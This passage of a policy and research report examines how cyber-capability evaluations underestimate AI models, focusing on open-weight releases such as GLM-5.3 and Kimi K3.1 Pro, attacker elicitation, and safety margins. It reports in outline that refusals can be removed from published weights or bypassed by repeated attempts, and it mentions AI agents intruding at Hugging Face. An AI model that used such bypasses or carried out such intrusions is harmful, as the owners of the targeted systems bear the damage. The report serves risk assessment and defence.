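Safeguards are another possible cause of low scores. CAISI turned off the separate filters around the closed models but left every model's trained-in refusals in place, and it did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, so refusals probably did not lower its ExploitBench score. CAISI notes that its tests with prompts alone give a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals.

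CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 also depends on how accurately tests measure Opus 4.6, which did poorly on ExploitGym but impressed Forescout. If the usual tests underestimate Opus 4.6, readers told that GLM-5.2 is "similar" will underestimate GLM-5.2 by about as much.

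## Open-weight releases and what attackers can add

CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 came too late to affect its release, and Z.ai could do little with them afterwards. As AISI points out, a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the power to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

An estimate for an open-weight model also has to stay right for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The ability an attacker can get from a fixed set of weights is the best result that any known set-up can produce:

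A(t) = the largest s(e) among all set-ups e that exist at time t

Here s(e) is the model's score with set-up e, a combination of scaffold, prompts, token budget and extra training. New set-ups keep appearing and the old ones remain usable, so A(t) can rise but never fall. A developer's test before release covers only the few set-ups it tried, while a rule-out claim about published weights covers A(t) for years to come. The threat to real systems can still shrink if their owners patch the flaws the model can exploit.

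### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and on hosted models they add filters that users cannot change. Published weights include only the trained refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get past the refusals of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

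According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the official GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. After Fasano and colleagues altered the weights to remove refusals, its refusal rate fell to 6%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, but the result is not surprising. Tom's Hardware notes that altered copies of open models are common, and AISI found that when DeepSeek V4 Pro declined a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

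The official version's refusal rate provides almost no evidence about what an attacker can do with the weights. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* makes this criticism, citing the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of releases that estimated harm from refusals.

Meta also looked beyond refusals when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It reported a study in which volunteers tried hacking tasks with only the internet and then with the model as well. The study found no significant improvement when they used the model. The same month, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, recommended monitoring open-weight models for signs of danger but not restricting them for the time being.

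Both judgments were reasonable for their time. But Meta's volunteers used the model as an assistant, and Naptime had shown a month earlier how much better a model can do when software runs its commands and returns the results. NTIA's advice to keep monitoring can improve the next decision but has no effect on weights already released.

### Eight hours on one chip

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the cheapest experiment that imitates a determined user, in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They argue that most audits of frontier models ignore attackers' freedom to keep improving an agent. Hacking suits such improvement because it has a strong verifier, a reliable check of whether an attempt worked, so an agent can adjust without a person marking its answers. Attackers also have a financial incentive to make the effort.

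Wei and colleagues gave the attacker a compute budget of 8 H100 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one of Nvidia's data-centre chips for eight hours, which costs $24 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Within this budget and without outside help, they improved an agent's performance on InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school puzzles that Palisade used, by more than 40% relative to its baseline.

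A 40% relative gain would take an agent from 20 solved tasks to 28, or from 60 to 84, which is not the same as a gain of 40 percentage points. The tasks are also easy, and better persistence and formatting help a lot on them. Palisade's gains on the same puzzles came from researchers who read transcripts and rewrote the agent by hand, while Wei and colleagues' attacker needs little more than a small amount of compute.

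The same study separates environments by whether they are stateful, meaning that the effects of one attempt carry over to the next. A program on the attacker's own computer can be restarted after every failure. A company network keeps logs and may lock an account, so an attacker has fewer chances to improve by trial and error. The 40% gain is most relevant to work where the attacker can start over after each attempt, such as searching downloaded software for flaws.

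### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it gave the model extra training to test how much an attacker could improve its hacking. The training barely helped, but the test's design and OpenAI's conclusion matter for later releases.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. They first trained a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag tasks and saved the professional-level tasks for the final test. Because the model could browse the web, they blocked every site they could find that held solutions.

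The specially trained model did slightly better on the professional tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. No version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's o3 on any of the cyber tests. Three other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points each.

OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High level for cyber, so gpt-oss also fell below High. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights would add little risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish them.

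That conclusion also cites existing open-weight models, but the study compared gpt-oss with them only on biology. Its only cyber baseline was o3. Being weaker than o3 is also limited reassurance, since Heelan had used o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel about three months earlier. The evidence that gpt-oss fell short of OpenAI's High level is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about how it compared with DeepSeek or Qwen models at hacking.

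The researchers gave several reasons why they "might undershoot" the model's maximum ability. Their training set was small and contained no real zero-days. Their scaffold was basic, and they cited work by others showing that agents do better when they delegate tasks to helpers. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints and dropped promising approaches too early.

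A better scaffold fixes some of these failures, as Palisade found when it raised its turn limit. The researchers investigated scaffolding only briefly and found it minimally effective. "Worst-case" is therefore too strong a name for their study, which tested extra training thoroughly but did little to test extra tools.

OpenAI fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks, compared with the 12 allowed in the standard test. It thought a well-funded group searching open-source code in private might manage that many attempts, but that the number would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. A reader worried about the first kind of attacker could therefore see gpt-oss as able to solve professional tasks, though rarely, while a reader worried about the second could see it as unable to solve them.

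Even so, the study is a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate. OpenAI published the budget, the training data sources, the failures and the reasons for doubt, so an outside team can see which set-ups were missing.

### A gap of four to seven months

By 2026, most of the open-weight models that worried governments came from China, and they were usually judged by how far they lagged behind the best closed models. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

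The four-month figure comes from AISI's short tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from a range called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. AISI has only a few ranges, so it gives this comparison less weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

AISI thinks that testing the open models without special elicitation lowered their scores only slightly, but this is a guess, because nobody did that elicitation. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports AISI's view, while Wei and colleagues' result suggests that an unadapted agent can have much room to improve.

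Price also affects what an attacker can do. At the developers' advertised rates, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 71 runs with V4 Pro. AISI's comparison gives every model the same number of tokens, which is fair for ranking models but understates what an attacker with a fixed budget could get from a cheap one. Extra runs would help only if V4 Pro sometimes got past the point where it usually stalls, and its low average on the range doesn't show that it does.

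AISI also warned that the narrowing gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If closed models improve sharply during the lag, open models can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows.

### One assessment of Kimi K3, two headlines

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and published their findings on 23 July. NIST describes the work as preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone.

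The table combines their figures with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited as far as full code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

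K3 also completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. If that run was counted as 32 steps, the other nine completed about 15 steps on average. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one complete success.

The institutes concluded that K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models, and that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. News outlets differed on which conclusion to put first. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and The Decoder both led with the comparison, though The Decoder also quoted the second conclusion in full. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with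 the complete run.

Both headlines are accurate, but comparing K3 with the latest US models is a poor guide to what its release made possible. In April, AISI described Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was giving only to selected partners, in almost the same words it used three months later for K3, which was days away from a public download. A reader who saw only that K3 was well behind would have missed this, because the US models had improved in the meantime.

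The assessment also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so refusals do not explain its low scores. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off. That is right for measuring ability, but it makes the comparison less relevant to ordinary criminals, who would face those safeguards.

The Decoder suggests a possible reason for the low score. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, though the accusation is unproven. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about exploits, and K3 could match Western models at general work while lagging at hacking. If this explanation is correct, K3's cyber score is a weak basis for reassurance, because further training on hacking should help a model that already has strong general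 skills.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Irregular ran K3 on its own machines for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 became the first open-weight model to earn a verified solve on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It had no verified solves on FrontierCyber, which tests vulnerability research on real targets. Irregular thought the strongest closed models still had a clear lead in turning partial progress into finished attacks, which broadly agrees with the government assessment.

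### More training on public weights

Further training by their developers later tested the K3 and GLM-5.2 weights more severely than any evaluator had. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by further training GLM-5.2. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training K3, though it also replaced some of the model's internal layers. Both sets of earlier weights were already public, so the difference between the old and new models shows roughly what more training can add to weights that anyone can download.

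GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits than GLM-5.2, which built no full exploits on ExploitBench in the joint assessment. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second Anthropic benchmark with 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded on none and GLM-5.3 on 4, while Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%.

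Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Moonshot's figures support the same conclusion. Moonshot's launch table lists GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview, so on this benchmark open models matched the April jump after a lag at the short end of AISI's range.

This does not contradict CAISI's July rating of GLM-5.2, because CAISI rated the model as Z.ai published it, and GLM-5.3 is a different model. But anyone who took the rating as a limit on what those weights could become was proved wrong within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, two months after publishing GLM-5.2.

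OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss added almost nothing to its hacking ability, partly because the attacker in OpenAI's threat model had a few hundred hacking puzzles to train on, which left the model's general weaknesses as an agent in place. Z.ai trained broadly for coding and agentic work, and hacking ability rose too. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot saw the same pattern in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, whose skill at finding and exploiting flaws rose steadily with general training. A specialised attacker may gain less from training a model on hacking than from making it better at long programming jobs.

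Few attackers could improve these models as Z.ai and Moonshot did. Both companies have large computing budgets, their own training methods and staff who built the original models. A rival company or a well-funded state might manage it. A criminal group almost certainly could not, but it did not need to, because the developers published the improved weights.

### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it. The Indian Express reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It kept general coding tasks. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

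It then compared two versions on an internal benchmark called xdev-bench-hard. The agent receives a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to gain the ability to run any code it chooses. The targets are recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences enabled. The version trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the filtered version, which Moonshot released, solved 81.0%.

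Developers rarely publish comparisons of a model with and without a safety measure, and Moonshot deserves credit for doing so. But nobody outside the company has verified the results, and the filtered model kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered score. The benchmark may also be very small. Moonshot's table gives two other scores on it, 85.7% and 57.1%, and all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19 unfiltered, 17 filtered, and 18 and 12 for the other two). If the benchmark has 21 tasks, the filtered model solved two fewer, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck. A benchmark of 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the scores, and would make the difference somewhat stronger evidence that filtering had an effect.

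OpenAI had seen a similar result in biology. It cut some biological data in gpt-oss's early training by about half, yet the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut.

Filtering has one advantage over trained refusals. To undo it, someone has to supply the missing skill with suitable data and a training run, rather than just remove the model's tendency to decline. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, and according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* the licence lets users modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. An outside team could therefore train the public version on exploit tasks and measure how much work it takes to get from 81.0% back to 90.5%. That experiment would be a better test of the filter than the benchmark is. An attacker willing to make more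 than three attempts per target would presumably recover part of the difference without any training.

The hacking ability that remains after filtering matters more than the filter itself. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's table, in which the filtered model scores 74.7% on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32.2% in July. Moonshot may have used a more generous set-up than the two governments, and it ran most of its tests at the highest reasoning setting, so the true gain could be smaller. However, only a very large difference in set-up would explain the whole gain.

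### Marginal risk, one release at a time

Developers who publish weights usually appeal to marginal risk in some form. Underelicitation can bias that comparison in either direction. OpenAI gave gpt-oss special training for the biology tests but tested other open models without it, which made its own model look more dangerous by comparison. The researchers acknowledged this and regarded it as erring on the safe side. A new model will instead look less dangerous by comparison if its developer tests it with a plain prompt and compares it with older models for which users have spent months building tools.

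Even a fair comparison can mislead when the reference point keeps moving. The table lists four Chinese open-weight models from one half-year.

| Model | Announced | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24.4% | AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 74.7% | Moonshot |

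The rows are not strictly comparable. In a test CAISI ran on its own earlier in July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, so the same model's score differed by three points between two government tests. Still, K3 was only about 8 points above the best open model before it, and each later release was 20 to 22 points above the last. K3.1 Pro was 50 points above the June model. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it could have described the first step as small and the later ones as extensions of what was already available.

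OpenAI's researchers warned in 2025 that a series of releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single one making a clear jump. They wrote that open-weight developers should therefore consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The simplest remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for example by comparing every new model with what was available on a chosen date.

Moonshot instead compared its model with older closed models. According to Maier, the company said that closed models released three or more months earlier still outperformed K3.1 Pro. Others can check this standard, but it allows any level of ability that a closed model has already reached. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Astra later broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. If Moonshot applied the same standard to its next model, an open-weight system almost as capable as Astra would have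 been acceptable by December.

The comparison also treats a closed model's ability as though the public could use it. Astra refused every risky request when Saebo and colleagues tested it through its public service. An attacker who can't get an exploit from Astra gains a lot from a somewhat weaker open model that refuses nothing. OpenAI had better grounds for using o3 to represent what attackers could already obtain, because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in the cyber tests.

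Moonshot could have made its case more strongly with a result from its own table. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Tom's Hardware counts among the popular open-weight models, scored 85.7% on xdev-bench-hard, above K3.1 Pro's 81.0%. If an open model was already better at these tasks, publishing K3.1 Pro added less to what attackers could do. But V4.1 Flash scored 0% on Anthropic's test of gaining control over a program. The two tests used different tasks and set-ups, and may have used different versions of V4.1 Flash. An argument that depends on which model is better therefore needs more than one benchmark.

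### The defenders' case for open weights

Open weights also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues criticise Z.ai's release in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), but they also describe GLM-5.3 as a potential gift to companies that want a cheaper way to scan their software for hidden bugs. Z.ai launched a scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside the model. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect older programs that rarely get a security review.

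AISI lists practical advantages of open-weight models. An organisation can run one privately, keeping its code in-house, and adapt it to its own systems. No provider can change or retire the model while the organisation depends on it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

Closed models also refuse requests from defenders, who need to discuss exploits when responding to an attack. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, the models that blocked every risky request also refused many safe ones. During the July intrusion at Hugging Face, according to The Decoder, the company fended off OpenAI's agents with the help of open-weight models.

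The size of the newest models limits casual misuse. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 puts its weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, far too large for a home computer. An altered GLM-5.3 is also too large to run on one, according to Tom's Hardware. But an attacker can rent the hardware, and smaller models are catching up. Given public information about two known flaws, the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash chained them into a working Chrome exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, for $20.40.

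The disagreement is largely about timing. Mythos Preview's restricted release let selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability became public, so defenders can benefit from a capable model without open weights. But a small company with old software was unlikely to be among those selected. Z.ai took a middle course with GLM-5.3, giving it to trusted partners first and holding back the weights for safety testing, but the weights were public by late September, less than seven weeks after the announcement.

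AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Underestimating open models makes that time look longer than it is. For example, a bank might plan to replace its exposed systems over six months because it expects open models to take that long to catch up with closed ones, when they caught up on exploit writing in about four.

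## How large a safety margin the errors imply

The bank in that example misjudged its deadline by two months. A developer or a government can state a safety margin in four units: months, score points, multiples of test compute and effective training compute. The same error can look modest in one unit and alarming in another, so the choice of unit affects the decision.

### Four units for the same error

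The simplest way to set a safety margin is in score points. A developer might place the danger level at 50% of tasks and treat any score above 35% as dangerous. But underelicitation doesn't lower every model's score by the same number of points, because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. AISI's hypothetical model solved 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference of 25 points. The larger budget multiplied its odds of success by about eight. If a larger budget did the same for every model, the difference in points would depend heavily on the starting score.

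| Score in a weak test | Score in a strong test | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7 |
| 5% | 30% | 25 |
| 50% | 89% | 39 |
| 80% | 97% | 17 |

A 15-point margin would be twice as wide as the first model needs and less than half as wide as the third one needs.

A margin in test compute is the ratio between what an attacker would have to spend to reach the danger level and what the evaluator spent. If each doubling of the budget adds *b* points, an attacker closes a gap of *g* points to the danger level by spending 2^(g/b) times as much as the evaluator. The hypothetical model gains 5.4 points per doubling, so an attacker would need 13 times the tested budget to close a 20-point gap and 47 times to close a 30-point gap. The evaluator can then judge whether any plausible attacker would spend that much.

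That judgment goes out of date as token prices fall, which AISI expects to put large budgets within reach of more people. If token prices halve every *h* months, a margin of *m* times the tested budget lasts about log₂(m) × h months. A 13-fold margin lasts about 44 months if prices halve every year (an invented rate) and about 15 months if they halve every four months. The developer of a hosted model can retest before the margin runs out. For an open-weight model, the margin has to last as long as anyone finds the model worth using.

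Effective training compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better training methods. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and training efficiency each triple, for a ninefold increase. If that took a year, 13 months of progress would be about an 11-fold increase. This unit is useful for deciding when to test again because a developer knows its training compute before it runs any evaluation.

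Training compute is a poor guide to hacking ability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes compute as the easiest threshold to measure but warns that more of it doesn't always mean more risk. It suggests using compute as a first filter and then comparing the new model with a reference model. GLM-5.3 shows why the second step is needed. Z.ai made it by further training GLM-5.2, and its ability to build exploits rose sharply, though total training compute may have risen only modestly.

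A margin in months is the time the best models need to improve by the size of the error. Months are the most useful unit for defenders, who can compare them with their patching schedules and with the time open-weight models take to catch up. They are also the least direct unit, because calculating them requires a trend as well as a measurement.

### Converting a sevenfold error into months

At the frontier, AISI's estimate of the time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when it raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. The conversion takes three steps:

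1. The error is 14 / 2 = 7, so the capped test understates the horizon sevenfold.
2. A factor of 7 is log₂(7) ≈ 2.8 doublings.
3. At AISI's published rate of 4.7 months per doubling, 2.8 doublings take about 13 months.

AISI also found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. That shortens the doubling time from 4.7 months to 2.9, so 2.8 doublings would take about 8 months.

The two results differ because they measure the gap along different trends. On the small-budget trend, the capped tests will reach 14 hours in about 13 months, although the best models can already handle such tasks with more tokens. The 8-month figure comes from tracing the large-budget trend backward, where a 2-hour result on the capped tests matches what the best models could do with 50 million tokens about 8 months earlier.

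Suppose a planner relies on the capped tests and knows that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The planner expects closed models to reach 14 hours in 13 months and open-weight models to do so in 17 to 20 months. But closed models have already reached 14 hours, so open-weight models could follow in four to seven months, which leaves the planner with about two-thirds to three-quarters less warning than expected.

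The 8-month error is also longer than the lag between open and closed models. If open models trail by the same number of months with a budget of 50 million tokens, the best open model would have a horizon of about 3 to 5 hours. An attacker with a downloadable model and a large token budget could then do more than the best closed model did in the capped test.

### Why the result is only a rough guide

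AISI's figures are rounded, and its 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in its suite. If the true horizons were anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 hours at the small budget and from 10 to 20 hours at the large one (invented ranges), the error would be between fourfold and 13-fold. AISI's doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. Combining these ranges gives a margin of 8 to 19 months on the slower trend and 5 to 12 months on the steeper one. The choice of trend is also debatable, because the 4.7-month doubling time covers models since late 2024, while the 60% figure covers only the past year.

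The conversion also assumes smooth progress, but *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a sudden jump. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for known Firefox flaws, and the model produced two working ones in several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000. Given the same flaws, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. Anthropic announced the two models about two months apart. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon should have grown by only about a third in that time.

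AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A model with an average lead of 8 months can therefore be much further ahead on some skills and worse than its predecessor on others.

Two further assumptions probably make the margin too small. The first is that 50 million tokens are enough. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not. The second assumption is that the scaffold was good enough. AISI did not vary it, and a better one could increase the error.

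The second is that an attacker needs an 80% success rate on each attempt, the rate AISI uses for its horizons. An attacker who can try 12 times needs only about 13% per attempt to succeed at least once 80% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The horizon at a 13% success rate is longer than at 80%, so the published figure understates what that attacker can do.

The calculation supports a safety margin of about a year, possibly half or nearly twice that, but only for a frontier model tested with 2.5 million tokens. These data give no basis for applying the same margin to a model tested with 50 million tokens or to a weak model that stopped improving early.

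### Margins in company policies and regulation

Company policies mostly express safety margins in words or calendar time. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place. The first condition is a safety margin, but someone has to judge how large it should be.

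GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it ran out of margin, meaning it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

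Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. For models used only inside the company, it allows itself 30 days for this analysis after deciding that a model poses significantly greater risks. It doesn't define "significantly" with a number.

Part of the margin has to cover growth between scheduled reports. If the best models' cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. On the steeper trend, the factors are 2 and about 4. A finding that a model is a factor of three below some level could be out of date before the next report, unless a new release triggered the extra analysis.

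For hacking, however, there is no threshold from which to measure a safety margin. Anthropic's table of thresholds has two rows on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned AI systems and one on automated research. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic as of January 2026, covering AI that can significantly enhance or automate destructive attacks. Anthropic said in its 2025 system cards that its policy set no formal cyber threshold, so the Forum's table makes the company's commitment look firmer than it was.

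Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that a model gets a closer look before it reaches them. This is a sound design, but the alert and the critical level both depend on the same tests. A hypothetical alert set at a quarter of the critical level would catch a model at the critical level if the test understated its ability threefold, but not if the test understated it sevenfold.

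OpenAI's precautionary ratings in effect add a safety margin. When the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it had reached that level, it allowed for an error of unknown size. But outsiders can't see how wide this margin is.

Several members of the Forum use tiers that trigger action "well before intolerable risk levels are reached", in the Forum's words. Microsoft, for example, has four tiers. At Medium, a model helps a low-skilled person with phishing and partly automates some steps of exploitation. At High, it gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The Forum doesn't estimate how many months of progress separate Medium from High, so it's unclear how early the action would come.

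The Forum explains why numbers are missing. Companies qualify their thresholds with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which developers have to interpret. Their elicitation methods aren't standardised either, so results are hard to compare. A 10-point margin at one company may therefore give more protection than a 20-point margin at another. Most of the frameworks also focus on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for expert state groups, who are the most likely to get better results from a model than evaluators do.

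The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice for these models lists cyber offence as one of those risks, along with chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Because these rules start from harm, a safety margin under them would have to cover errors in estimating harm as well as errors in the model's test score.

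Publishing a precise safety margin creates legal risk for companies in some places. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk and to abide by them. This gives companies a reason to make vague commitments.

### Three ways to allow for the error

An evaluator can multiply the result by a fixed factor, keep testing until more compute stops helping, or assign the higher rating as a precaution.

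| Method | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | Almost nothing beyond the ordinary test | Zero scores, weak models, and any period in which the factor is changing |
| Testing until the curve flattens | Long runs, skilled staff and harder tasks | Suites that are too easy, and attackers with a better scaffold |
| Precautionary rating | Safeguards and lost access for models that may not need them | Developers who overrate their own tests |

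A multiplier is easy to apply to a time horizon, but the factor grows as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a government treats an 8-hour horizon as dangerous. With a sevenfold correction, a model would reach that threshold when the capped test measured its horizon at 69 minutes. Once the capped horizon had doubled three times, the factor would be about 24, and the trigger would have to drop to 20 minutes. A government that kept the 69-minute trigger would miss models it meant to catch.

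Multiplying a score by a safety factor doesn't help when the score is zero, and it can push a percentage past 100. It also penalises models that had already reached their limit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had on The Last Ones. It is best used to pick out the models that need a longer test.

AISI has the longer test in mind with its minimum informative budgets. The test is affordable, since 350 runs of 50 million tokens cost about $3,500, and raising the limit to a billion tokens, 20 times as many, would bring that to at most $70,000. Time is a bigger obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, and at that pace a billion tokens would take about nine days. An evaluator who then found a fault in the scaffold would have to start again.

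A flat curve of success rate against budget can support a numerical safety margin. If none of 355 runs first succeeds during the last doubling of the budget, the chance of a new success in that doubling is probably below 3/355, or under one percentage point. If later doublings add no more than that, an attacker who spends 16 times as much raises the success rate by less than four percentage points.

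But those 355 runs come from 71 tasks with five runs each, and five failures on one task tend to have the same cause. Counting each task as one independent result gives a limit of about four points per doubling and 17 points for the attacker's four doublings. A larger and more varied set of tasks would narrow the margin more than extra runs on the same tasks.

The curve can also flatten before a model reaches its limit. A model that solves everything has a flat curve at the top of the scale, which doesn't show how it would do on harder targets. On memory corruption tests in Meta's format, scores plateaued at a low level, but the plateau disappeared with better tools.

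The precautionary rating is for cases where the tests are too easy, scores are still rising at the largest budget the developer can afford, or the developer has no time for long runs. For a hosted model, the developer can relax the extra safeguards later if better tests justify it. For open weights, precaution means delaying the release, publishing a weaker version or not publishing at all. Precaution is therefore most burdensome for open-weight models, where errors are hardest to reverse.

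The methods work better in sequence than as alternatives. Multiplying the capped result takes almost no time and shows whether the model might be near the threshold. If it might be, the long test is worth running, even though it takes nine days. If that test is inconclusive, the higher rating should stand until other evidence resolves the question.

### A sevenfold error is not sevenfold risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), then at Cisco, argue that testing what a model can do covers only part of a risk assessment. The rest depends on how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill or helps them avoid detection.

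Phishing is the main example. Language models write convincing fraudulent emails cheaply, so an increase in attacks seemed likely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. An industry monitoring group saw a steady increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domains. Something other than writing the emails probably limited the attackers. If so, a test that underestimated a model's skill at writing them would have made little difference to anyone's safety.

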